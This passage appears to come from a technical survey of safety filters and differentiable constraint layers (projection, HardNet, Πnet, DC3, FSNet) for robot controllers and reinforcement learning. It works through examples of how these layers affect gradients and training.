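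*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) gives a formula for a robot moving freely on a plane under two constraints. The formula has four cases: neither constraint is active, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, extend the case-by-case formula to any number of constraints. Because the number of cases grows combinatorially with the number of constraints, their controller keeps using the formula for the last known set of active constraints and calls a solver only when a check shows that the set has changed. They intended the method for flight software, where certifying a solver for every situation is difficult, and for reinforcement learning on graphics processors, where thousands of simulations would each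 need a solution at every step. Other layers run an iterative solver inside the network.

### Whether the nearest action is the best one

Projection minimizes the change to the action, which need not minimize the harm to the task. Return to the constraint 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 and the proposal (1, 1), and suppose that the performance lost by departing from the proposal is

(u₁ − 1)² + 16(u₂ − 1)².

The projected action, (0.4, 0.2), loses 10.6. The action (−0.5, 0.875) is also on the boundary and loses only 2.5, although it is about 50% farther from the proposal. Projection greatly reduces the second component, which affects performance most. The choice of units also affects the result. If an engineer recorded the second component in units a quarter of the size, its values would be four times larger, and ordinary projection would select the better action.

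Replacing an unsafe action with the safest one available can be worse than projecting it onto the safe set. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this replacement ignores the task and makes a robot jitter as control switches back and forth. Its filter samples candidate actions and looks for one close to the proposed action among those that a learned safety estimate accepts. Projection onto a fixed convex set also never moves two proposed actions farther apart, so a small change in the proposal cannot cause a jump in the output.

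Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that projecting a policy that is optimal without constraints does not always give the best safe policy. They recommend choosing the permitted action with the highest value under the learner's own *action-value function* Q(x, u), which estimates the total future reward after taking action u in state x. This would be ideal if Q were accurate and easy to optimize, but a neural network's Q can have many local peaks, and searching them at every time step is slow.

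*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the projection but weights each direction by how sharply Q falls as the action moves away from its peak. If Q is exactly quadratic in the action, the weighted projection gives the best permitted action, as the weights 1 and 16 do in the example. If Q is not quadratic, the paper's bound on the loss depends on how quickly Q's curvature changes. The weights do not affect safety, because the set of permitted actions stays the same. In simulation, a quadrotor with the weighted filter tracked its path more closely near obstacles, with a similar amount of computation. However, the simulated constraints included a slack variable, which allows violations but penalizes them, so the experiment did not test a strictly hard constraint.

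Weights can also make the computation easier. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies weights for which clipping separate quantities to their limits gives the exact projection. In the second row of the table, clipping u₁ and u₁ + u₂ to zero gives (0, 0), which is not the nearest safe action in Euclidean distance but is the nearest when distance is measured by the changes in those two quantities. Weights chosen to simplify the computation are not guaranteed to suit the task.

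The choice of correction matters less if the policy trains with the filter in place. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, even if the filter doesn't choose the nearest permitted action. This is because the policy can learn to propose the best safe action, which the filter will leave unchanged. The theorem assumes that the filter blocks only actions leading out of the largest control-invariant set. A filter built on a smaller convex region can block the best safe action, and training can't make up for that. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly a real algorithm learns, which depends partly on how the layer affects the gradients.

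When every action is forbidden, the safe set is empty and there is nothing to project onto. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a network to imitate projection by penalizing both the size of the correction and the predicted harm above a safety threshold. When no action meets the threshold, a heavy enough penalty on harm steers the output toward the least harmful action. In tests, a humanoid robot with 29 joints kept its balance after a light push and stayed clear of a nearby person, represented by boxes. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. The harm predictor is also a trained network, so the paper treats its output as an estimate and claims no formal guarantee for the deployed controller.

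## Solving an optimization problem inside the network

A short formula can project an action onto one linear constraint, but a controller with dozens of constraints usually needs a numerical solver. Adding a solver to a trained network is easy. Training the network with the solver in place is harder, because the training algorithm has to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the final action. This requires the derivative of the solver's answer with respect to the network's proposed action. An *optimization layer* solves an optimization problem, outputs the solution, and also supplies this derivative.

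### Differentiating the solution

*Unrolling* computes the derivative by recording every step of the solver and applying the chain rule backward through all of them, which takes more memory with each iteration. *Implicit differentiation* uses only the equations that the answer satisfies, regardless of how the solver found it.

Suppose that the equations F(u, p) = 0 determine the solution u for given inputs p. If the inputs change by a small amount dp, the solution has to change by a du that keeps the equations true:

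(∂F/∂u) du + (∂F/∂p) dp = 0.

If the matrix ∂F/∂u is invertible, then by the implicit function theorem u is a smooth function of p near this point, and solving the linear system for du gives the derivative of u with respect to p.

For a quadratic program, the equations come from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In the earlier example, with g = (3, 4) and C = 2, projection onto 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 moved the proposal (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2), with a multiplier λ of 0.2. Two of the conditions are equations:

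u − u_prop + λg = 0 and λ(g·u − C) = 0.

If only the proposal changes, differentiating them gives

du + g dλ = du_prop and λ g·du + (g·u − C) dλ = 0.

The output lies on the boundary, so g·u − C is zero and the last equation reduces to g·du = 0. In other words, the output can only slide along the boundary. Solving for du gives

du = du_prop − g(g·du_prop)/‖g‖²,

or, with the numbers filled in,

du₁ = 0.64 du_prop,₁ − 0.48 du_prop,₂
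du₂ = −0.48 du_prop,₁ + 0.36 du_prop,₂.

If the first component of the proposal rises from 1 to 1.1, these equations predict that the output will change by (0.064, −0.048). Projecting the new proposal from scratch gives (0.464, 0.152), which confirms the prediction.

When the proposal is strictly inside the constraint, λ is zero and g·u − C is negative, so dλ = 0 and the output matches the proposal. If the proposal is exactly on the boundary, the last equation becomes 0 = 0 and the derivative is undefined. Ordinary networks have similar kinks, where training software picks a value for the derivative.

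Training uses these equations to pass gradients back to the network. Suppose again that the performance lost is (u₁ − 1)² + 16(u₂ − 1)². Its gradient at the output (0.4, 0.2) is (−1.2, −25.6), which becomes (11.52, −8.64) after passing through the layer. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first component of the proposal and raises the second. If training could move the proposal directly, one step of size 0.01 would cut the loss from 10.6 to 8.7, and further steps would bring the output to (−0.5, 0.875), the best permitted action. The network learns to make proposals whose nearest permitted action is good. The layer discards the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, which can slow or stop learning.

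With many constraints Gu ≤ h, the same steps give

du + Gᵀdλ = du_prop and diag(λ) G du + diag(Gu − h) dλ = 0,

where diag places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. Training has to solve only one linear system of this size per example, however many weights the network has.

Implicit differentiation also shows how the output depends on the constraint. Raising C from 2 to 2.1 moves the output to (0.412, 0.216), so a training algorithm could improve performance by relaxing the limit. A safety layer therefore has to prevent the algorithm from changing the constraint.

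### From OptNet to energy controllers

Amos and Kolter introduced this kind of layer for quadratic programs in *OptNet* (2017). Their solver handles a batch of problems at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and reuses its matrix calculations, so computing the derivative takes almost no extra work. Safety was not their main aim. They let training adjust the constraints, and their network learned the rules of small Sudoku puzzles from solved examples.

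Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana applied the idea to robot arms in *OptLayer* (2017). The designer fixes the constraints, and the layer only projects the network's output onto them. This let the researchers train reaching movements by trial and error both in simulation and on a real arm.

OptNet handles only quadratic programs. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019), by Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, presented software called cvxpylayers. It accepts a convex problem in nearly ordinary mathematical notation, translates it into a standard form, solves it and differentiates the solution. An engineer can impose a curved constraint, such as a limit on the length of a force vector, without deriving gradients by hand.

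PROF, short for "projected feasibility", brought such layers to energy systems. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) trained policies to operate a building and to control inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. The projection used a model of the building or grid to keep temperatures or voltages within limits. In their tests, PROF kept the building comfortable while improving energy efficiency by 4% over earlier methods, and it met every voltage limit on a simulated grid with 37 connection points. Because temperatures and voltages are part of the system's state, keeping them within limits depends on the model as well as the solver.

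### HardNet: a formula for several constraints

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid the solver when the constraints are linear. Their layer accepts constraints of the form b_low ≤ Au ≤ b_high, where the matrix A and both limits may change with the state. It outputs

u = u_prop + A⁺[max(0, b_low − Au_prop) − max(0, Au_prop − b_high)],

with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, each entry of Au is the matching entry of Au_prop clipped to its permitted range. Constraints that the proposal breaks end up exactly at their limits, and the others keep the values they had.

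Goel's shortcut lacks this last property, so under the constraints u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ u₁ it turned the proposed action (1, 0.5) into a forbidden one. HardNet keeps the difference u₂ − u₁ at −0.5 and outputs (0, −0.5). This action is permitted, but the nearest permitted action is (0, 0).

The formula can also overcorrect badly when two boundaries are nearly parallel. Suppose the constraints are u₁ ≤ 0 and 0.01u₂ ≤ u₁, and the proposal is (1, 0). The nearest permitted action is again (0, 0), but HardNet holds 0.01u₂ − u₁ at −1 and outputs (0, −100), a command few motors could carry out.

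The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. If a robot has two motor commands, limiting the range of each uses both rows and leaves none for an obstacle. In Min and Azizan's control experiment, the controller set two accelerations for a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles, and the constraints did not limit the accelerations.

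Each obstacle imposed one linear inequality on the accelerations. The table gives the average cost of a run and the largest constraint violation accumulated over a run. The cost grows with distance from the target and with control effort.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| network trained without constraints | 421.9 | 157.6 |
| network trained with a penalty | 480.1 | 6.9 |
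| DC3, an iterative layer | 480.2 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 518.9 | 0 |
| fixed controller with a quadratic-program filter | 948.3 | 0 |

The penalty method and DC3 produced paths that appeared to clear the obstacles but violated the constraints, which required a wider margin around them. HardNet had no violations, and its control cost was 8% higher than that of either method. The fixed controller had a far higher cost because it was designed without regard to the obstacles and never trained with its filter. HardNet ran in 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 579 milliseconds for that filter.

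In another test, the researchers trained networks to solve optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, the most constraints the formula can accept. HardNet reached an average objective of −14.10 with no violations, close to a conventional solver's −14.28, and took 6.7 milliseconds compared with the solver's 1,182.

Hard constraints can also improve accuracy where training data are missing. Min and Azizan fitted a curve to 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested it from −2 to 2, with constraints known over the whole range. The mean squared error was 0.16 for HardNet, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a network trained with a penalty. The constraints gave HardNet information about the curve where it had no data. When the training data covered the whole range, the methods were about equally accurate.

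For general convex constraints, Min and Azizan propose projection with a differentiable solver such as OptNet or cvxpylayers. They describe this version, HardNet-Cvx, as a conceptual framework, and their experiments use only the formula.

### Πnet: a solver built for projection

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2026), in *ΠNET*, designed a solver specifically for projection layers. Their method, *operator splitting*, replaces one difficult set with two simple ones. For the constraint 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2, the layer adds a variable a and requires a = 3u₁ + 4u₂ and a ≤ 2. The equation describes a plane and the inequality a box, and a short formula gives the projection onto either one.

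The solver, known as the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, keeps a working point s and repeats three steps:

1. Find z, the point on the plane nearest to s.
2. Find t, the point in the box that best balances closeness to 2z − s with closeness to the network's proposal.
3. Replace s with s + ω(t − z), where ω is a step size between 0 and 2.

The successive values of 3u₁ + 4u₂ are 7, 2.19, 2.007 and 2.0003 when the solver starts from the proposal (1, 1) with ω = 1 and equal weights in step 2. The excess over the limit shrinks 26-fold with each round after the first but never reaches zero. Πnet takes its output from z, which always lies on the plane, so equality constraints hold after any number of rounds. Inequality constraints hold only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so stopping early can leave a small violation.

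Once the solver has converged, another round no longer changes s, so s = Φ(s, u_prop), where Φ is one round. Πnet computes the derivative by applying the implicit function theorem to this equation, as can also be done with the KKT conditions. It solves the resulting linear system with an iterative method, limited to 25 steps by default. Πnet therefore does not need to store the solver's history.

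The constraints can combine linear equalities and inequalities, ranges, second-order cones (which can limit the length of a vector) and several other convex shapes, all of which may depend on the input. There can be any number of constraints, regardless of the number of outputs, but it must be possible to satisfy them all at once. If the set of permitted outputs has curved boundaries, the convergence proof also needs a point strictly inside them.

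Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on families of optimization problems with linear constraints. The small problems had 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. In the table, "general-purpose layer" means a quadratic-program solver from the JAXopt library with implicit differentiation, and "nonconvex" refers to the objective, since the constraints were always convex.

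| Median time | Conventional solver | General-purpose layer | Πnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| one small convex problem | 1.9 ms | 14.2 ms | 5.5 ms |
| 1,024 small convex problems | 1.9 s | 0.16 s | 0.013 s |
| one large nonconvex problem | 10.2 s | 58 ms | 6.3 ms |
| 1,024 large nonconvex problems | about 3 hours | 19.4 s | 0.28 s |

The first row most closely resembles a robot correcting one action at a time, and the conventional solver is fastest there. It takes 0.6 milliseconds if it reuses calculations from earlier problems of the same form. Πnet has the advantage on large problems and on batches, which matter most in training. On the small nonconvex problems, 25 passes through the training data took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers and 4 seconds with Πnet on a GPU.

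In that comparison, Πnet's average constraint violation was zero to five decimal places, while cvxpylayers averaged 0.00005. Grontas and colleagues report that in a simple control example, all 1,000 test outputs met the constraints to within 0.001. An engineer who needs strict compliance has to set limits slightly tighter than the real ones to allow for errors of this size.

### Layers that search for a permitted action

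An exact projection layer finds the single permitted point nearest the network's proposal, either directly or to any chosen accuracy. A *feasibility-seeking* layer starts from the same proposal and reduces the constraint violation step by step until it reaches a permitted point, which need not be the nearest. It can handle nonconvex constraints, but its guarantee holds only if the search succeeds.

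Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, split the work into completion and correction. The network outputs only some of the variables, and the layer solves the equality constraints for the rest. It then reduces any violation of the inequalities by gradient descent. If p is the part that the network chose, y the completed output and g(y) ≤ 0 the inequalities, each correction has the form

p ← p − γ∇ₚ‖max(0, g(y))‖²,

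with a matching change in the other variables, as *SOMTP* (2024), a paper on robot trajectory planning, sets out. The network trains through these steps.

The result depends heavily on the step size γ. For 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 and the proposal (1, 1), each step multiplies the excess over 2 by 1 − 50γ. With γ = 0.01, the excess halves at each step, falling from 5 to about 0.005 in ten steps. With γ = 0.001, it is still about 3 after ten steps. With γ = 0.05, the first step takes 3u₁ + 4u₂ down to −5.5, which satisfies the constraint. But if 3u₁ + 4u₂ must also be at least 0, the violation grows from 5 to 5.5 and then to 6.25, and the search diverges.

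Grontas and colleagues found that DC3 diverged in training on their large problems until they reduced its step size to 10⁻⁸. Even then, its constraint violations were too large for the answers to be useful. But DC3 had no measurable violations on the 100-variable problems in Min and Azizan's test. According to Min and Azizan, DC3's guarantee holds only in the limit and only for linear constraints.

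Completion can also fail, as Min and Azizan show with the constraint x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, where x is the input. At x = 0 the constraint fixes y₂ and leaves y₁ free, while at x = 1 it fixes y₁ and leaves y₂ free. A network that always predicts the same variable and solves for the other will therefore fail at one of these inputs.

*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) handles equalities and inequalities together. Starting from the proposal, its layer minimizes φ, the sum of the squared violations, using L-BFGS, a standard method that adapts its steps to the curvature. Every permitted point has φ = 0, so the equations for the minimum do not determine which permitted point the search will reach. FSNet therefore cannot use implicit differentiation and has to unroll the search, but it saves memory by tracking only the first few steps. The training loss also penalizes the distance between the proposal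 and the final output.

Nguyen and Donti prove that plain gradient descent reaches a permitted point, if one exists, provided that φ is smooth and satisfies

‖∇φ‖² ≥ 2μ(φ − φ_min)

for some positive μ. This inequality means that the slope can vanish only where the violation is as low as possible, so the search has nowhere else to get stuck. The violation then shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step.

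Nonconvex constraints can break that assumption. Suppose an action u is permitted only if u³ − 3u ≥ 3, which requires u to be at least about 2.1. The left side has a local peak of 2 at u = −1. A search that starts at u = −1.5 and takes small uphill steps stops at this peak, 1 short of the limit, even though permitted actions exist.

In tests on problems with 100 variables, FSNet's constraint violations were close to zero. On convex problems, its objective values were within 0.2% of the optimum on average, and on nonconvex problems they were sometimes better than a conventional solver's. FSNet was 85 to 3,000 times faster than the solver on batches of smooth nonconvex problems, though it ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a single processor. Nguyen and Donti note that FSNet also worked well on problems that do not meet the assumptions of the proof, but the evidence of safety for those problems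 is experimental, as it is for penalty methods.

| Layer | Constraints it accepts | What holds after a finite computation |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet formula | independent linear constraints | all constraints, up to rounding |
| Πnet | convex | equalities; inequalities only in the limit |
| DC3 | equalities and inequalities, including nonconvex | equalities, if completion works; inequalities only in the limit, for linear constraints |
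| FSNet | equalities and inequalities, including nonconvex | nothing exactly; all constraints in the limit, if the search cannot get stuck |

### What a constrained network can represent

Enforcing a constraint can make a network useless. For example, a layer that always outputs full braking would keep the vehicle from hitting the wall, but also from going anywhere. Min and Azizan prove that their layers do not restrict a network in this way.

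HardNet builds on the *universal approximation theorem*, under which a large enough network can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. It proves that if plain networks can approximate a class of functions, networks with the HardNet formula can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The inputs must come from a bounded region that includes its boundary, and the matrix A must vary continuously with them. A similar theorem covers projection onto any convex set that depends on the input, with closeness measured as an average over inputs.

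The proof for projection relies on the fact that projecting a forbidden proposal from the network always brings it closer to a permitted target action. The target, the proposal and its projection form a triangle. Because the permitted set is convex, the angle at the projection is at least 90 degrees, so the opposite side, from the proposal to the target, is the longest. For example, if the target is (0, 0) and the network proposes (1, 1), projection onto 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 reduces the error from 1.41 to 0.45. A plain network that approximates the target policy well therefore does at least as well with the projection layer added. The HardNet formula can increase the error, but only by a bounded factor, so a more accurate network can compensate.

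The theorem implies that, with the right weights, the network can closely approximate any policy, good or bad, that satisfies the constraints coded into it. It does not provide a way to find those weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and follows local slopes, so it may settle on a poor policy even when the network could represent a far better one.

Grontas and colleagues trained one network with a projection layer, Πnet, and another with penalties for violating the constraints, adding the projection to the second only after training. With the projection in place, both networks could represent the same functions and met the constraints equally well. After about 8 seconds of training, the network trained with the projection was 0.2% worse than the optimum on average, and the one trained with penalties was 2.2% worse. Training for 50 seconds reduced the first figure to 0.07%,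 but more training did not help the network trained with penalties.

### Nonconvex and disconnected sets

Projection layers depend on convexity for a unique answer, solver convergence and the triangle argument. In many driving and flying tasks, the permitted set is not convex, because an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe positions. Grontas and colleagues planned paths for up to 15 vehicles with limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, but left avoiding collisions between the vehicles to future work.

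Grontas and colleagues suggest *sequential convexification*, in which the layer replaces the true set with a convex approximation near the current answer, solves the problem and repeats. For a round obstacle, the approximation can be everything beyond a straight line that touches the circle. Every position in this region is safe, so the constraint remains hard, but the layer also excludes safe positions on the other side of the obstacle. For other shapes, a straight-line approximation may include forbidden points, in which case the guarantee is lost. They also mention methods that stretch a nonconvex set continuously into a ball. These methods can handle a bent set but not one in separate pieces, because continuous stretching can't join the pieces.

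The safe set can split into separate pieces when a controller has to commit to one of two options. For example, a car approaching a junction might avoid another vehicle either by braking at 1 m/s² or more or by accelerating at 1 m/s² or more, so the safe actions are u ≤ −1 and u ≥ 1. Each piece is convex, so a layer can project onto both and pick the nearer result. Its output is always safe, but it jumps from −1 to 1 as the proposed action moves from −0.01 to 0.01. Between the pieces, the derivative is zero on either side of this jump, so the gradient does not indicate whether the other option might be better.

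Trying every piece also becomes slow. If a robot can pass each of ten obstacles on the left or the right, there may be 1,024 combinations to check at every time step. A planner, or a separate output of the network, can instead choose one nonempty piece, so that the layer solves an ordinary convex problem. Even a poor choice produces a permitted action, because every piece contains only permitted actions.

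## How a constraint layer changes what the policy learns

Projection onto the safe set 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 turns the proposed actions (1, 1), (1.6, 1.8) and (4, 5) all into (0.4, 0.2), because they lie on the line perpendicular to the boundary at that point. The robot does the same thing and earns the same reward each time, so the learner has no evidence that (1, 1) was closer to a permitted action than (4, 5). Markgraf and colleagues call this mapping of many unsafe actions to one safe action *action aliasing*. It can stop the policy from improving, though it does not weaken the safety guarantee.

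### The direction that the layer deletes

The layer's *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to the proposal. For one active linear constraint g·u ≤ C, the derivative from the previous section, written as a matrix, is

J = I − ggᵀ/(g·g).

Multiplying J by g gives

Jg = g − g(g·g)/(g·g) = 0.

Because J is symmetric, backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the output by J itself to get the gradient at the proposal. This removes any part of the gradient parallel to g.

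The damage depends on where the best permitted action lies. If it lies on a flat stretch of boundary, training can move the output along the boundary to it, as in the earlier example with the weights 1 and 16. Suppose instead that the performance loss is the squared distance to (−0.2, −0.6), which is well inside the safe set. At the output (0.4, 0.2), the gradient is (1.2, 1.6), which equals 0.4g for g = (3, 4), so the layer passes back (0, 0). The network keeps proposing (1, 1) and the robot keeps executing (0.4, 0.2), although the ideal action is permitted and one unit away.

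When the action has a single component, the layer deletes the whole gradient. For the vehicle at 26 metres and 10 m/s, projection turns every acceleration above 0 into 0. If gentle braking at −1 would be best, a network that proposes 1.5 gets no signal to lower its proposal. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, give a similar example in which an action must not be negative. Projection is then the same function as the ReLU, a common network component that outputs zero for every negative input and blocks the gradient there. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be worst early in training, when proposals are likely to be far from the safe set.

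The gradient loses more directions at a corner, where several constraints are active at once. Gros and colleagues show that for linear constraints the Jacobian is NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that run along all the active boundaries at once. Each independent active constraint removes one column, so a seven-joint arm with three such constraints has four directions left, and a two-component action at a corner has none. For example, with the constraints u₁ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, every proposal in the wedge between the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). If the best permitted action is (0, −1), a network that proposes (1, 0.5) gets no gradient, even though the output could reach that action by moving along the boundary u₁ = 0.

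A curved boundary also weakens the directions that remain. For a disc of radius 1 centred on zero, the Jacobian outside the disc is

J = (I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²)/‖u‖,

where u is the proposal. If the proposal is 10 units from the centre, only a tenth of the gradient along the boundary gets through.

### Placing the layer in the environment or in the policy

During training, an engineer can treat a projection layer as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the learning algorithm needs no changes. It proposes an action and observes the next state and reward. In the second, the algorithm treats the corrected action as the policy's output and passes gradients through the layer. Either way, the finished controller is a network followed by the layer.

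The difference lies in the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. A deterministic policy always proposes the same action in a given state, and training moves that action in the direction in which the critic's estimate Q(x, u) rises. With the layer in the environment, the critic estimates the value of proposals, safe or unsafe. With the layer in the policy, it estimates the value of executed actions only. If P(u) is the projection of u, two perfect critics would satisfy

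Q_env(x, u) = Q_pol(x, P(u)), and therefore ∇Q_env = J∇Q_pol.

With perfect critics, the policy gradient would therefore lose the same directions under both placements. Markgraf and colleagues call the first case a *flat-lining critic*, because the critic's estimate is constant along the line from (0.4, 0.2) through (1, 1) to (4, 5). A real critic is a smooth network fitted to limited data, so its estimate is rarely flat, and the remaining slope may still move the policy back toward the safe set. The projection's Jacobian has no such fitting error, so it always removes the gradient along that line.

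Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the layer is treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment, because any given network followed by the layer produces the same executed actions either way. Like the theorem of Oh and colleagues, this result concerns only the best policies, which training may not find in either case.

Mixing the two placements leads to errors. Gros and colleagues warn against taking the critic's gradient at the executed action and applying it to the proposal as if there were no layer. Suppose a single weight θ is the proposed action in two states. In the first state, only u ≤ 0 is safe, and the value is 2u. In the second, every action is safe, and the value is −(u − 1)². For any positive θ, the layer outputs 0 in the first state, so the best choice is θ = 1. An algorithm that leaves out the layer's Jacobian still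 adds the first state's slope of 2, even though raising θ no longer changes the executed action there. It settles at θ = 2, where 2 − 2(θ − 1) = 0, which lowers the value in the second state without raising it in the first.

Q-learning has a related problem. It has no separate policy network and picks the action with the highest estimated Q. Since the robot never executes unsafe actions, it has no data to correct their estimates, and one of them may have the highest estimate by chance. This is another reason to search only the permitted actions, as Gros and colleagues recommend. They apply the same restriction when computing the value that the critic learns to predict.

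*Stochastic* policies draw their proposals at random, usually from a normal distribution, and training makes a proposal more likely if it turned out better than expected. This requires the derivative of the proposal's log-probability but not the derivative of the layer. The executed action would be awkward to use here, because projection piles up probability on the boundary and leaves no ordinary density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still correct on average if the algorithm combines the probability of the original proposal with the advantage of the executed action:

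∇J = E[∇log π(u_prop | x) · A(x, u)].

In this formula, J is the expected return and the advantage A is how much better the action did than the policy's average in that state.

Some algorithms estimate A from rewards and a critic that takes only the state as input. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two placements give these algorithms identical updates, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the "action" is the proposal or its correction. Runs that start from the same weights and use the same samples therefore have the same policy throughout training. The proof covers algorithms that follow the formula directly, not modified ones such as PPO.

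Stochastic policies still suffer from aliasing. If the vehicle at 26 metres draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, about 99.9% of them are above 0, and the layer turns all of these into coasting. The learner therefore gets almost no data on braking to compare with coasting.

### Penalizing the correction

The usual remedy is to penalize the squared size of the correction, w‖u_prop − u‖². At the proposal (1, 1), the penalty's gradient is w(1.2, 1.6), which points in the direction that the layer removes. Markgraf and colleagues compare three ways of using the penalty.

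When the layer is part of the environment, the engineer can subtract the penalty from the reward. The critic then has a slope outside the safe set and also accounts for corrections that an action will cause later. In principle, this leaves the best deterministic policy unchanged, because a policy that proposes only safe actions pays no penalty. But a policy that explores at random will stay away from the boundary. Suppose that only u ≤ 0 is safe, the reward equals the executed action, and proposals vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, raising the mean always increases the expected reward, because the layer replaces any positive proposal with 0. With a penalty weight of w = 2, the best mean is about 0.57 below the limit, because the policy gives up some reward to avoid corrections.

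With the layer in the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the direction that the Jacobian removes. The engineer can instead add the squared correction directly to the loss that trains the policy network, as in PROF, the energy controller described earlier. This *per-sample distance loss* bypasses the layer, but it penalizes only the current correction, not later ones. Its slope also shrinks to zero at the boundary. In the example where the best action is (−0.2, −0.6), it would draw the proposal from (1, 1) toward (0.4, 0.2) but no further.

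Markgraf and colleagues introduce a third remedy, a *penalty critic*, which is a separate network that estimates the discounted sum of present and future corrections for each proposal. The policy network trains to raise the ordinary critic's estimate, using gradients that pass through the layer, and to lower the penalty critic's estimate, using gradients that bypass the layer. Because the penalty critic's estimate includes later corrections, its slope can be nonzero at the boundary of the safe set. In a demonstration at one fixed state, 50 updates with the penalty critic moved the policy into the interior of the safe set, while the distance loss moved it only to the boundary.

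### Results on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, tested the placements and remedies on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum;
- holding a quadrotor in position with two thrusts despite random disturbances;
- steering a point robot past three obstacles to a goal;
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C.

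The experiments used two learning algorithms. TD3 trains a deterministic policy with a critic that takes both state and action, while A2C trains a stochastic policy with a critic that takes only the state. Each version was trained seven times, and each trained policy was tested for ten episodes.

The table gives the average return for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For the remedies, it shows the result with the best of four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2, which gives them a slight advantage over the plain versions.

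| Task | Layer in environment | with reward penalty | Layer in policy | with distance loss | with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the layer in the policy was slightly better on the pendulum and much worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs never converged. This fits the theory, since the exact Jacobian always deletes a direction and an imperfect critic may not. Both remedies improved results on all four tasks, and in statistical tests at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty. Returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 in the navigation task, so small differences in the table mean little.

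The better remedy depended on the task. The penalty critic did better in balancing and heating, where the best actions are often well inside the safe set. In navigation, an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best permitted action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set. The distance loss gave the best result there because it moves the policy to the boundary and no farther.

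The weight of the penalty also matters. With the layer in the environment and a weight of 2, the pendulum policy learned to avoid corrections at the expense of the task. It needed none in testing, but its return fell from −11.5 to −45.5.

For A2C, the two placements gave identical results, as the theorem predicts. Plain A2C did very badly on the pendulum, with a return of −177.1 and about 170 corrections per run. The layer kept the pendulum within its safe set, but the policy had not learned to balance it. A reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and a distance loss raised it to −7.1. But in navigation, plain A2C did well, with a return of −19.5, and every remedy made it worse.

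Training TD3 for 10,000 steps with gradients passed through the layer took about 3.6 times as long as with the plain environment version for navigation, 6 times for the pendulum, and 12 times for the quadrotor and the building. In navigation the layer only has to place an action inside a given set, whereas the other tasks need a larger optimization problem to ensure that every state reachable at the next step is safe. The reward penalty added no measurable training time. These figures come from cvxpylayers running on a CPU, and Markgraf and colleagues expect newer layers such as Πnet to reduce the difference. For now they recommend placing the layer in the environment as a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

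### Training toward a permitted reference action

Leaving out the Jacobian biases training, but it can also help a stuck policy. In the example with its best action at (−0.2, −0.6), applying the gradient (1.2, 1.6) directly to the proposal would lead it back to the safe set. Lin and colleagues get a similar effect by giving the network a permitted action to imitate. Their method builds on the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, which optimizes over a convex set by moving toward points of the set, so that it never has to leave. For each state in a batch of training data, it takes four steps:

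1. Project the network's proposal to get a permitted action u.
2. Among all permitted actions, find the c that maximizes c·∇Q(x, u).
3. Form the reference action u_ref = u + α(c − u), where α is a step size between 0 and 1.
4. Train the network to reduce ‖u_prop − u_ref‖².

The reference action lies on the line between two permitted actions, and the set of permitted actions is convex, so the reference action is permitted too. The method uses the projection only to compute a target and never differentiates it.

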